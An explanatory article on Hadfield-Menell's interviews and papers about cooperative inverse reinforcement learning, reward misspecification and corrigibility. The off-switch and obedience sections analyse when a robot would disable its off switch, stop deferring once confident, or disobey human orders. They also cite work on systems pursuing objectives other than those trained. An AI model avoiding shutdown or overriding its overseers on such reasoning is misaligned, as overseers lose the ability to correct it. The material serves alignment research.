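# Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Future of Life Institute interviews on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

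## The two interviews and their central argument

Value alignment is the problem of getting a machine to pursue what its users or designers want. Most artificial intelligence research takes the goal as given and studies how well a machine can reach it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the theory should include the choice of goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a formal proposal for this, a game (CIRL for short) in which a human and a robot both work toward the human's goal but only the human knows at the start what it is.

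Hadfield-Menell explained the thinking behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in two interviews with Lucas Perry, who hosted the AI Alignment Podcast for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018) opened the series. The institute dates it 4 April 2018, but podcast feeds date it 25 April, as in Metacast's listing of the same title (2018). It lasts almost an hour and a half and covers obedience, ethics and whose preferences a machine should serve. The eighth episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), came out on 17 January 2019 and focuses more closely on CIRL. Perry recorded it in Puerto Rico at Beneficial AGI 2019, a conference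 on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could match people at most kinds of task. Hadfield-Menell had given a talk on CIRL there on 3 January, according to the schedule in Gronlund (2019), *Beneficial AGI 2019*. The interview probably took place on 6 January, because Perry mentions in it that a panel he moderated on 5 January was the day before.

Hadfield-Menell came to alignment from robotics. Around the end of his first year as a doctoral student (or the start of his second, according to the later interview), his adviser returned from a sabbatical talking about misaligned objectives and existential risk, and suggested a complete change of direction. About a year later, Hadfield-Menell made alignment his main subject. Neither interview names the adviser, but it was almost certainly Stuart Russell, one of his three advisers at Berkeley. Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty*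 places Russell on sabbatical in Paris in 2014, already rethinking the practice of giving machines a fixed objective. Hadfield-Menell now runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, according to Boston University's profile *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*.

### The vocabulary

The argument depends on how AI researchers write down a decision problem. A coffee-making robot can illustrate most of the terms, and Hadfield-Menell uses one in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

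The standard form is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in (cup empty, cup full, cup on the floor), a set of actions (brew, pour, carry), and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. It also has a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action: say, 10 for a full cup on the table and minus 1 for each minute the owner waits. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything useful for predicting the next one. A policy is a rule that says what the robot does in each situation, such as "if the cup is empty, brew; if it is full, carry it to the table". Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected value of

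R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where R is the reward function, s and a are the state and action at each step, and γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that discounts later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a cup worth 10 now is worth 9 if it arrives one step later. The researcher supplies everything here except the policy, and that includes R.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In the first Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell described it as a bet about how to generalise. If a man walks to the same café every morning and one day finds it shut, a robot that has only memorised the walk predicts that he will stand at the locked door, while a robot that has inferred that he likes coffee predicts that he will go to another café. But inferring a reward function is not enough to make a robot helpful. In a later interview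 with the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined a robot that watches someone's morning routine and naively adopts the reward function it has inferred, so it washes its own face and then tries to drink the coffee.

A proxy reward is the reward function a designer writes down, which may differ from what the designer wants. In Hadfield-Menell's thesis, the owner ranks drinks with a simple metric and leaves the purchasing to a robot. The robot finds that black-market beans, grown by environmentally destructive methods, free up money for fancy brewing equipment, and the metric does not penalize buying them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which the thesis quotes in Marilyn Strathern's wording, from her writing on how British universities audit their teaching: "once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Perry's example was test scores, which give a school some indication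 of its pupils' ability until it starts teaching to the test.

### From economics to the designer's desk

Early AI researchers wanted to build something intelligent but had no formal account of what that meant. In both interviews, Hadfield-Menell says they found one in economics: the rational agent, or *Homo economicus*, who takes a set of preferences as given and picks the action that best satisfies them. The model described real people rather badly, but it was a good guide for building machines that reach goals, and he explains why in his thesis. Nearly all the programs one could write for a robot in a cluttered room do nothing coherent. A designer who states a goal and uses an optimisation algorithm to find the behaviour at least gets a robot that accomplishes something.

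This history is compressed and a little unfair to economics. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves stress that misalignment between a principal and an agent, such as an employer and an employee, is a core part of economists' analysis. AI researchers adopted the economic model of a rational individual but left behind much of the literature on what happens when one such individual works for another.

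The second step in the argument concerns how AI researchers work in practice. In the second Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell told Perry that a designer writes down an objective, chooses an algorithm, looks at the resulting behaviour, then changes the objective, the algorithm or its settings and runs it again, until the robot does what the designer had in mind. This differs from the theoretical account, in which a robot learns to vacuum a room by optimising its objective. Graduate students teach one another how to do this work, but little of it appears in published papers. He bases this on experience and cites no survey. He had done the work himself, and recalled on AXRP that when he worked on motion planning, he was responsible for making sure that the tests, the simulations and finally the robots did what he wanted.

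The Markov decision process contains only the final version of the objective. Designers revise the objective outside it, so the theory has no way to represent an objective as wrong, and a machine that perfectly maximises a bad reward function counts as a perfect machine. Hadfield-Menell therefore called misspecified objectives "a bug in the theory" in 2018. He thought treating the objective as given had been a fine way for the field's founders to make progress while almost nothing worked. The omission also does little harm in a laboratory, where a researcher can break some hardware and try again. Outside the laboratory, designers often have to get the details right the first time.

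An obvious reply is that a badly chosen objective is the designer's mistake, just as an engineer who enters the wrong load for a bridge has made a mistake and not found a bug in mechanics.

Hadfield-Menell answered, in the second interview, that a machine can recover from a wrong model of the world but has no comparable way to recover from a wrong goal. If the coffee robot believes its tray holds four cups when it holds three, the fourth cup falls and the robot learns from the error. But suppose its reward function counts cups poured, when the owner cares about cups drunk. The robot could pour forty cups and record each one as a success, and pouring more would never reveal the error. In the formal version, given in the thesis, a learner with unlimited data can identify how the environment works but cannot identify the goal without additional assumptions about how goals relate to behaviour.

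He qualified the claim with "at least by default," which matters because a robot can also observe its owner shouting at it to stop pouring. But a robot with a fixed reward function has no reason to treat the shouting as evidence about its reward. At most, the shouting helps it predict that someone is about to interfere. For the shouting to count as evidence about the reward, the designer must build in an assumption about how people's actions reflect what they want, and that assumption can also be false. The contrast also concerns what a machine can correct in the long run, and a correctable error can still do harm, since a car with a wrong model of ice can kill someone before it learns better.

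### YouTube's recommendations as a test

Hadfield-Menell illustrated the flaw with an example from the news. On 10 March 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had published an essay in *The New York Times* reporting that whatever political material she looked for on YouTube, the site recommended something more extreme. The *Columbia Journalism Review* summarised the essay in *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018). Hadfield-Menell told Perry that this was arguably a misspecified objective, because YouTube was optimising for engagement and people in the process of being radicalised are very engaged. He also put some of the blame on users who had discovered that outrage wins responses, and he could see why the company hesitated to do anything that looked like censorship.

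The factual basis was thin. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called Tufekci's exercise unscientific but noted that a *Wall Street Journal* investigation had reached similar conclusions. Later research has mostly contradicted the strong version of the story. In the best-designed test, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the algorithm's influence from viewers' own choices. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, 93 of them from a group with far-right viewing habits, and had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from each history. One account then copied the real user for another 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations, one taking the top sidebar suggestion, one a random sidebar suggestion and one a random homepage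 suggestion. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the real user, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers.

Other work suggests why recommendations might look bad but have little effect. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a simple simulation where the algorithm favours extreme content but does not drive its consumption, because it appeals to so few people. The research surveyed in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) also attributes consumption mainly to users' own preferences, subscriptions, and links from other sites.

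None of this establishes how the system behaved when Hadfield-Menell spoke. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used histories from October 2021 to December 2022, so their bots tested the system after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. YouTube credits those changes with a 70% fall that year in the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to. A fall that large suggests that the earlier recommender had been showing people a fair amount of such material, but it doesn't show whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

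A harder question is whether the objective was wrong at all. If YouTube wanted engagement because engagement sells advertising, then the recommender did what its owner wanted and the harm fell on other people. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish a system's direct goals, which are those of its operator, from social goals. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, suggests asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. On that view, a better theory of objectives would not have helped much, since the remedy lies in regulation or pressure on the company. Hadfield-Menell concedes part of this in a footnote to his thesis, where he says that even with a good definition of healthy engagement, someone would have to decide who writes it and get companies to adopt it.

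YouTube's own record is better evidence for him than the radicalisation story. Its engineers learned in 2011 that a click on a video did not mean that anyone had watched it, so in 2012 they added watch time. Later they added surveys to find out which viewing people had valued. More recently a YouTube director, Beaupré, said that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value", according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. This is the same loop that the designer goes through in the robotics laboratory, but it took years and involved the public. At each stage the algorithm could optimise the measure it had, but people had to notice that the measure was wrong. This part of his diagnosis holds whether or not the recommendations radicalised anyone.

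### Where to draw the box

Hadfield-Menell told Perry in 2019 that AI researchers have drawn a box around the last component of a larger process and called that component the AI. He would draw the box around the person and the machine together and ask whether the pair behaves rationally, meaning that it does as well as it can by the person's preferences when only the person knows them directly. A solution then needs a strategy for the person to teach and a strategy for the machine to learn. The person could teach by writing down a reward function and the machine could learn by maximising it exactly as written, but these strategies may work poorly together even if the optimisation is flawless.

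In both interviews, Hadfield-Menell used a chess thought experiment that shows why inspecting the machine alone is not enough. An assistant suggests moves to you, and nine times out of ten the move is bad. Most people say the assistant is not aligned with you. But suppose it is searching for a win, which is exactly what you want. It always finds a win that lies within ten steps, but it cannot search any further. People who hear about the search first nearly always call the assistant aligned but stupid. Hadfield-Menell took the puzzle as a sign that nobody, himself included, knew how to define alignment for a machine of limited ability. It does at least show that a machine's having the right goal guarantees little about how well it helps you.

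Hadfield-Menell's earlier steps do not require his proposal to include the instructor in the theory of the rational agent. One could accept everything he says about the designer's loop and respond with better testing and more careful audits, without changing the theory. He argues for going further on the grounds that practitioners have already developed ways of instructing machines that seem to work, and that only a theory that includes the instructor can explain how those methods affect final performance or which of them will still work after a mistake.

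Treating the person and the machine as one system also requires deciding who the person is. This is easy for a coffee robot, but for YouTube it might be the viewer, the advertiser, the company or the public. Hadfield-Menell was aware of this problem, and said in 2018 that he was still trying to get a good grasp of what is possible with one robot and one person. CIRL therefore begins with the simplest case he could find, a single human who already knows what they want and whose wants never change.

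## How cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works

A CIRL game takes the Markov decision process and adds a second player and a secret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep its states, transition probabilities and discount factor, except that the next state now depends on what both players do. The other parts are new or changed:

- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- Θ, the set of values that θ (theta) can take, where θ is the hidden parameter that fixes what the human wants
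- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), a single reward function that both players share
- P₀, the prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ before play begins, and which both players know

The game starts with a world state and a value of θ drawn from the prior. Only the human sees θ. For a robot that makes drinks, θ might be 1 if its owner wants coffee and 0 if the owner wants tea. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see each other's choice. The world then moves to its next state. Both players earn the same reward, but only the human sees it, as Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP. If the robot could see the reward, it could often work out θ without help.

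The human and the robot share a reward, so the human gains from teaching and the robot from learning whenever a better-informed robot will earn more reward later. The game therefore needs no explicit rules for teaching or learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for teaching because it assumes that people act as they would if no robot were watching. But someone making coffee in front of a new robot might well slow down or show it where the spare supplies are.

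Researchers now often call CIRL and its close variants assistance games. Hadfield-Menell uses that name for a wider class of games and treats CIRL as the simplest one.

### What the robot has to remember

A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it as evidence arrives. The best action depends only on the current belief, so the agent can forget the history that led to it.

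In a CIRL game the hidden part is θ and the evidence is what the human does. When the human takes action a in state s, the robot updates by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a human with that θ would do a in s

Suppose the robot starts at even odds between coffee and tea. It thinks a coffee drinker reaches for the coffee jar nine times in ten and a tea drinker once in ten. If the owner reaches for the jar, the robot's belief that the owner wants coffee rises from 50% to 90%. However, the formula never gives any probability to a value of θ that started with none. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell's example was Facebook, which could measure how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it.

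The human's strategy determines the last term in the formula, and the human can choose that strategy with the robot's learning in mind. In most games with private information, this makes planning intractable, because each player has to track beliefs about the other's beliefs. CIRL avoids this problem because θ is the only private information and it never changes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that when the players take turns, this also lets the human compute the robot's belief, since both know the prior and see every action.

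To prove that the game reduces to a POMDP, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but does not know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "if you want coffee, fetch the jar; if you want tea, fill the kettle". The human applies the rule to the θ that only they know. Every pair of strategies in the game matches some plan for the coordinator, who faces a POMDP whose hidden state is the world state paired with θ. With 100 world states and 5 values of θ, it has 500 hidden states. It follows that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, apart from the human's own knowledge of θ. (One reviewer, in the reports that NeurIPS published, doubted the proof.)

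The reduced problem is still hard because the coordinator has so many rules to choose from. In a cooking game from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, each player has four actions and there are two possible recipes, so the coordinator has 4 × 4² = 64 choices at every step (the thesis gives 32). With ten recipes, it would have more than four million, but an algorithm in the thesis avoids listing the human's rules.

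### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a game in which the human and the robot each move once. To the human, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely. The human moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

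In the first case, the human demonstrates like an expert, making whatever is worth most at that moment. If θ is below ½, the human makes two staples. The robot sees them and concludes that θ lies between 0 and ½, with an average of ¼. Because it will get no more evidence, its best choice is to act as if θ equalled that average. At ¼, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so it makes staples. By the same reasoning, it answers two paperclips with 90 paperclips. It answers one of each with 50 of each, because the expert makes a mixed pair only when θ is exactly ½.

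The human can now work out what each opening move leads to.

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making two staples is better than making one of each only if 92(1 − θ) is more than 51, which means θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Making two paperclips is better than making one of each only if θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those values, the human should make one of each.

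When θ = 0.49, the expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot adds 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. The teacher makes one paperclip and one staple, worth 1.00, and the robot adds 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. Compared with the expert, the teacher loses 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.10 on the second. The robot has no reason to change its responses when the human teaches this way. After it sees two staples, its average estimate of θ drops to about 0.22, and making staples is still its best response.

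Performing the task as well as possible is therefore not always the best way to demonstrate it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption, common in inverse reinforcement learning, that a demonstrator just does the task well. But the example proves only that expert demonstration can fall short. Averaged over all values of θ, the total is 69 with expert demonstration, about 69.27 with teaching, and about 69.28 if the robot knows θ from the start. Teaching removes nearly all of the shortfall caused by the robot not knowing θ, but that shortfall was only about 0.28.

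In the cooking game, a cook and a robot make either a sandwich, which needs two portions of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. A cook who ignores the robot might start with meat in either case, and the robot would learn nothing about which dish the cook wants. In the optimal solution, a cook who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and a cook who wants a sandwich does nothing on the first turn, because adding any ingredient would confuse the robot more. In Hadfield-Menell's simulations with three ingredients, pairs using the optimal solution always made the right dish, while pairs using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

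### The navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a robot that moves around a grid. The reward at each square was a sum of 3 or 10 features, weighted by θ. Each feature was strongest at a known point on the map and faded with distance. For the first half of the game, the human steered, starting from the middle of the map, while the robot watched. Then the robot started from a random square and moved on its own.

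An expert demonstrator heads for the square with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns where the best place is and little else. The teacher instead picks the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is how much of each feature the path collects, and φ_θ is how much the robot would expect to see from someone with the true θ. The number η sets how much reward the teacher gives up for clarity. In the paper's illustration, the teacher visits both high-reward areas.

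In the experiment, both demonstrators received the same 500 randomly drawn values of θ. The experiment measured the robot's regret, which is the reward it lost by not knowing θ. It also measured how far the routes favoured by the inferred reward differed from those favoured by the true reward (the KL divergence), and the distance between the two reward functions. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his thesis, and lower is better on all three measures.

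| | 3 features, expert | 3 features, teacher | 10 features, expert | 10 features, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in routes | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The teacher did better on every measure. With ten features, regret fell by nearly three quarters, but the inferred reward stayed almost as far from the true reward as before. The teacher seems to have conveyed what the robot needed to choose good routes while leaving much of θ unclear.

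A second test varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. The robot assumed a noisily rational human, one who usually picks the better option but errs more often when little is at stake. The higher the parameter λ, the fewer errors the robot expected. Regret was lowest at middling values of λ, where the robot expects some imperfection and can learn from the human's detours. At λ = 0 the robot treats behaviour as random and learns nothing from it. At very high λ it expects only the single best path, and many values of θ share the same best path, so the human can't show the robot which value is correct.

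Both tests used a program in place of a person. The program was built with knowledge of which learning algorithm the robot was running, and real users seldom have that knowledge.

### When teacher and learner disagree about the code

The theorems describe the best the pair could do if they agreed on their strategies before the human saw θ, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program the human half. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell proves that two players can each respond perfectly to the other and still do badly together. Suppose a robot will meet lava after training, and some people like lava while others hate it. Training has no lava but several equally good routes, so the human could signal a preference about lava by choosing a particular route. If the robot ignores the choice, the human has no reason to signal, and if the human picks at random, the robot has no reason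 to pay attention. They can also agree that one route means "lava is good" and do very well. But a robot that learned the opposite convention would head for the lava whenever the human hated it.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that if the human has a keyboard, one solution is to type out the reward function and leave the rest to the robot. Hadfield-Menell agreed and said such codes can carry almost unlimited information but are brittle, since a small mismatch could leave the robot minimising what the human wants. Imitation carries less information, but it relies only on people doing roughly what they want, and their mistakes tend to be small when the stakes are high. He joked that a code turns a preference specification problem into "a preference specification specification problem." This seriously limits CIRL as a recipe for building machines, because the strategies that score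 best in the theory often depend most on an agreement that nobody has made.

### Wants that change or conflict

CIRL assumes that θ exists, that it never changes and that the human knows it. In the second Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell said that θ encodes what the human would like the system to do in general, and that he does not claim to know what human preferences are. He had treated what people want as fixed so that he could make technical progress on a related problem.

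On AXRP he offered two readings of θ, each of which satisfies one assumption but violates another. It could be something like a person's welfare, in the moral philosopher's sense. That might well stay fixed, but people do not know it at the outset and their behaviour reflects it in complicated ways. Or it could be closer to how someone feels that day, which people know and act on, but which changes.

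Later work has relaxed both assumptions. Hadfield-Menell described a game, from a paper led by Lawrence Chan, in which people discover what they like by trying things, as a visitor from a society without tea or coffee would have to. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows θ to differ from one round to the next. A fixed θ can also include foreseeable changes, such as "coffee before noon and tea after", but not changes that nobody foresaw. When Perry raised the case of someone who becomes addicted to drugs, Hadfield-Menell replied that it is very hard to distinguish this from a person finding something they really like, and that a friend who calls it bad is adding a moral judgement. A robot in a CIRL game has only the judgements that its designers put into the prior and the model of the human.

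Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, disputes the assumption that θ exists. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes. If some values cannot be ranked, the reward function that the robot is trying to learn does not exist. An assistance game can represent uncertainty about which reward function a person has, but it assumes that the person has one. In Spizzirri's view, keeping several objectives only delays the problem, because the machine must eventually act, and any act implies a trade-off. Spizzirri also argues that machines change what our values mean. An assistant that has to ask for consent might build such rapport with its users that they agree to things they would once have refused.

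The point about incommensurable values is the stronger one, because letting θ vary doesn't answer it. It matters little for coffee or staples, but it does matter for the hope, at the end of the 2016 paper, of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", since there may be no single right purpose to converge to. Spizzirri's alternative, a machine whose values keep developing through contact with people, also has to act, and Spizzirri concedes that it still faces the trade-off when it does. The objection therefore limits what an assistance game can guarantee, but it doesn't show that another kind of machine could guarantee more.

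### The chess program's heuristic

In the second Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell described a version of his chess assistant that is harder to judge. The program looks for a win but searches only three moves deep. Most positions have no win that close, so it needs a heuristic, a rule of thumb such as adding up the value of the pieces, to choose among them. Someone could have chosen the heuristic carelessly, or even to make the program lose, and the program would still have the right goal and take any win within three moves. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that he could describe the search without mentioning the heuristic, although the heuristic decides almost everything about how well the program plays.

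He then imagined replacing the program's search with a table of all its moves, computed in advance. The table plays exactly as the program did but contains no goal. Perry suggested measuring alignment by the chance that the machine achieves what you want. Hadfield-Menell answered that, by this measure, no machine could be aligned with a person whose goal is unachievable, and that asking how well a machine does on a reward function is just the standard question of whether its policy is optimal.

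CIRL also uses the standard measure, expected reward, but applies it to the two players' strategies as a pair. It therefore scores the program and the table equally, and it gives an honest but weak assistant the same score as a stronger one that someone has sabotaged to the same level of play. The differences appear when the search gets deeper. A program with the right goal should eventually improve even if its heuristic has been sabotaged, because it finds more wins before relying on the heuristic, while a program that searches for lost positions gets worse. Anyone worried about more capable machines needs to know which kind they have, and they can't learn this from the expected reward of one pair of strategies.

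### Whether the frame rules anything out

In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell called CIRL "a uniting framework" for other approaches to alignment, but warned that he was biased because it was his own research area. In debate, AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. He described this as a human strategy of judging combined with a robot strategy of arguing against another copy. Eric Drexler had proposed replacing general-purpose agents with collections of AI services, which Hadfield-Menell saw as a particular choice of strategy for the robot. He found embedded agency the hardest to fit into the framework. This work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treats an agent as part of the world it reasons about, while CIRL begins with two separate players who each have a list of actions. When Perry asked whether CIRL subsumes the other approaches, Hadfield-Menell said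 that this was "not quite right" and that CIRL gives him a way to compare them, though he had not written up the comparison.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can describe almost any machine that takes instructions, because a strategy is any rule that maps what a player has seen to what the player does. Even a machine with its own goal counts as a robot player with a bad strategy, since the definition gives both players the human's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this by saying that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, since a designer who knew the right reward function could program it in. That claim may be false. Spizzirri cites work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on how a trained system may come to pursue an objective other than the one its designers trained it on.

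Once someone specifies the prior, the available actions and a model of the human, the framework can be used to work out limits on what the robot can learn. In the office-supplies game the human has one move and three options, so the robot can end up with at most three different beliefs about θ, whatever code they agree on. If the robot could make a thousand different mixtures, the human could not tell it exactly which one to choose under any strategy. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that finding such limits is the main use of computing the best pair of strategies. If the robot would still be unsure about something important under those strategies, the people deploying it need more interaction or more information first. The results are only as reliable as the assumptions, and in the off-switch game, where the human can stop the robot, the most important assumption is how rational the human is.

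## When a machine unsure of its goal accepts correction

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Corrigibility is a machine's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether a robot that doesn't know exactly what the human wants would be more corrigible than one that takes its goal as given.

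The game is a CIRL game with a single round. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either lets it go ahead (worth U) or switches the robot off (worth 0)

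Acting at once stands for disabling the switch or any other way of avoiding oversight.

Suppose first that the human is rational and approves the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], because the human stops every harmful action and allows every helpful one. Acting is worth E[U], which includes the harmful cases, and switching off gives up the helpful ones. Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good, since waiting loses nothing when the robot is right and prevents harm when it is wrong.

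The result depends on the link between the human's decision and U. If the robot shut down at random, as it might in a lightning strike, waiting would be worth something between 0 and E[U], and the robot could always do at least as well by choosing for itself. A robot that is certain about U also gains nothing by asking. Waiting ties with its own choice if the human is perfectly rational, and loses if the human might make the wrong decision. (The paper's formula for this case swaps its two lines, but the conclusion stands.)

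### A human who makes mistakes

People are not perfectly rational, and sometimes a machine shouldn't offer them control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the child an off switch would be reckless. To cover such cases they model a noisily rational human, who approves the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

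The human always judges correctly when β is 0 and chooses almost at random when β is very high. When β is 5, the human approves an action worth 10 about 88% of the time and an action worth 1 about 55% of the time.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is the best option exactly when

σ² · E[π′(U)] > |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The left side grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's answer depends on how good the action is. The right side is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. As in the toddler example, a confident robot supervised by an erratic human should therefore not wait.

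An invented example, not taken from any of the papers, makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. The human judges it correctly with probability q. Then

acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

waiting is worth 10pq − 10(1 − p)(1 − q) = 10(p + q − 1)

so waiting wins only if q is greater than p. The human has to be more reliable about this action than the robot is.

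| | Acting | Waiting, q = 0.8 | Waiting, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| p = 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) give the general calculation, which allows any belief about U and different human error rates for good and bad actions.

The example also shows that learning can give the robot a reason to stop asking. Suppose it starts at p = 0.6 and asks a human who is right 80% of the time, and the human approves. By Bayes' rule, its belief that the action is good rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. That is above 0.8, so if the same action comes up again, the robot does better by going ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell conceded the general point in the first Future of Life Institute interview, saying that a system that learns may begin open to human control but that the mathematics predicts "it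 should lose that incentive over time."

Obeying the human lowers the robot's reward here, but listening alone does not. At p = 0.9, a robot that hears "no" from this human should still put the chance that the action is good at about 69%, so it would go ahead if it were free to ignore the answer.

### The price of obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that are free to disobey. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot treats the order as evidence about θ and then does whatever it thinks best. A robot with a correct model of the human never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and it does better unless the human is perfectly rational. As it learns, it eventually follows only the orders that are optimal. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot eventually gains from being free to disobey,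 though this gain takes longer to reach because the orders are poorer evidence.

The robot's model of the human is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so Milli and colleagues simulated robots with incorrect models. Their simulations had 10 actions, each described by 10 randomly drawn features, and a human with β = 2 whose true reward was a weighted sum of the features. A robot whose model included extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but it still reached the highest possible advantage because it could learn that the extra features didn't matter. A robot whose model left features out obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders.

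A small case in the paper shows why. Three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the features the robot can see, so no weighting of those features makes the middle action better than both of the others. If the human orders the middle action because of a feature the robot can't see, the robot can only interpret the order as a mistake, and it disobeys in the first round.

Milli and colleagues found that a cruder way of learning partly solves the problem. Their robot picks the θ that makes the human's orders most probable and ignores its prior. It follows the first order it gets whenever some θ could justify that order. Unlike the theoretically optimal robot, it behaves the same even if its value for β is wrong. The robot can therefore test whether it is missing features by obeying for ten rounds and checking how many of those orders it would have followed if each had come first. If it would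 often have disobeyed, it is probably missing features and should go on obeying. In the simulations, robots that used the test did better when features were missing and just as well when none were.

Hadfield-Menell thinks the main reason to want an off switch is that designers may have left out features that matter. On AXRP, Filan worried that robots that calculate whether to defer might get the calculation wrong. Hadfield-Menell answered that whether a robot should calculate depends on how well its designers have identified what matters. A self-driving car may do better by calculating, since a driver who has to take over suddenly can do worse than the car's best guess. When designers are less sure that they have listed every important feature, he would have the machine simply defer, at least for a long initial period. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a designer who has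 forgotten a feature will often believe the list is complete.

### A written reward as evidence

A robot could better choose when to defer if it knew which parts of its reward function to doubt. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues derive that doubt from the environment in which the designer developed the function. Designers adjust a reward function until the robot behaves well in some test environment, so the function is good evidence of what they want there, but not elsewhere.

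In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, and the robot later meets some. If w stands for the weights in her true reward function and w̃ for the weights she wrote down, the model is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the total of each feature that the robot can expect to collect in the test environment when it follows w̃. Alice is thus more likely to write weights that produce behaviour she truly likes there. (In this model a higher β means fewer mistakes, the reverse of its meaning in the off-switch game.) The robot then applies Bayes' rule to work back from w̃ to w. Since the test environment contained no lava, a reward function that punishes lava and one that rewards it would have led to the same routes. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from what Alice wrote, and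 stays as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

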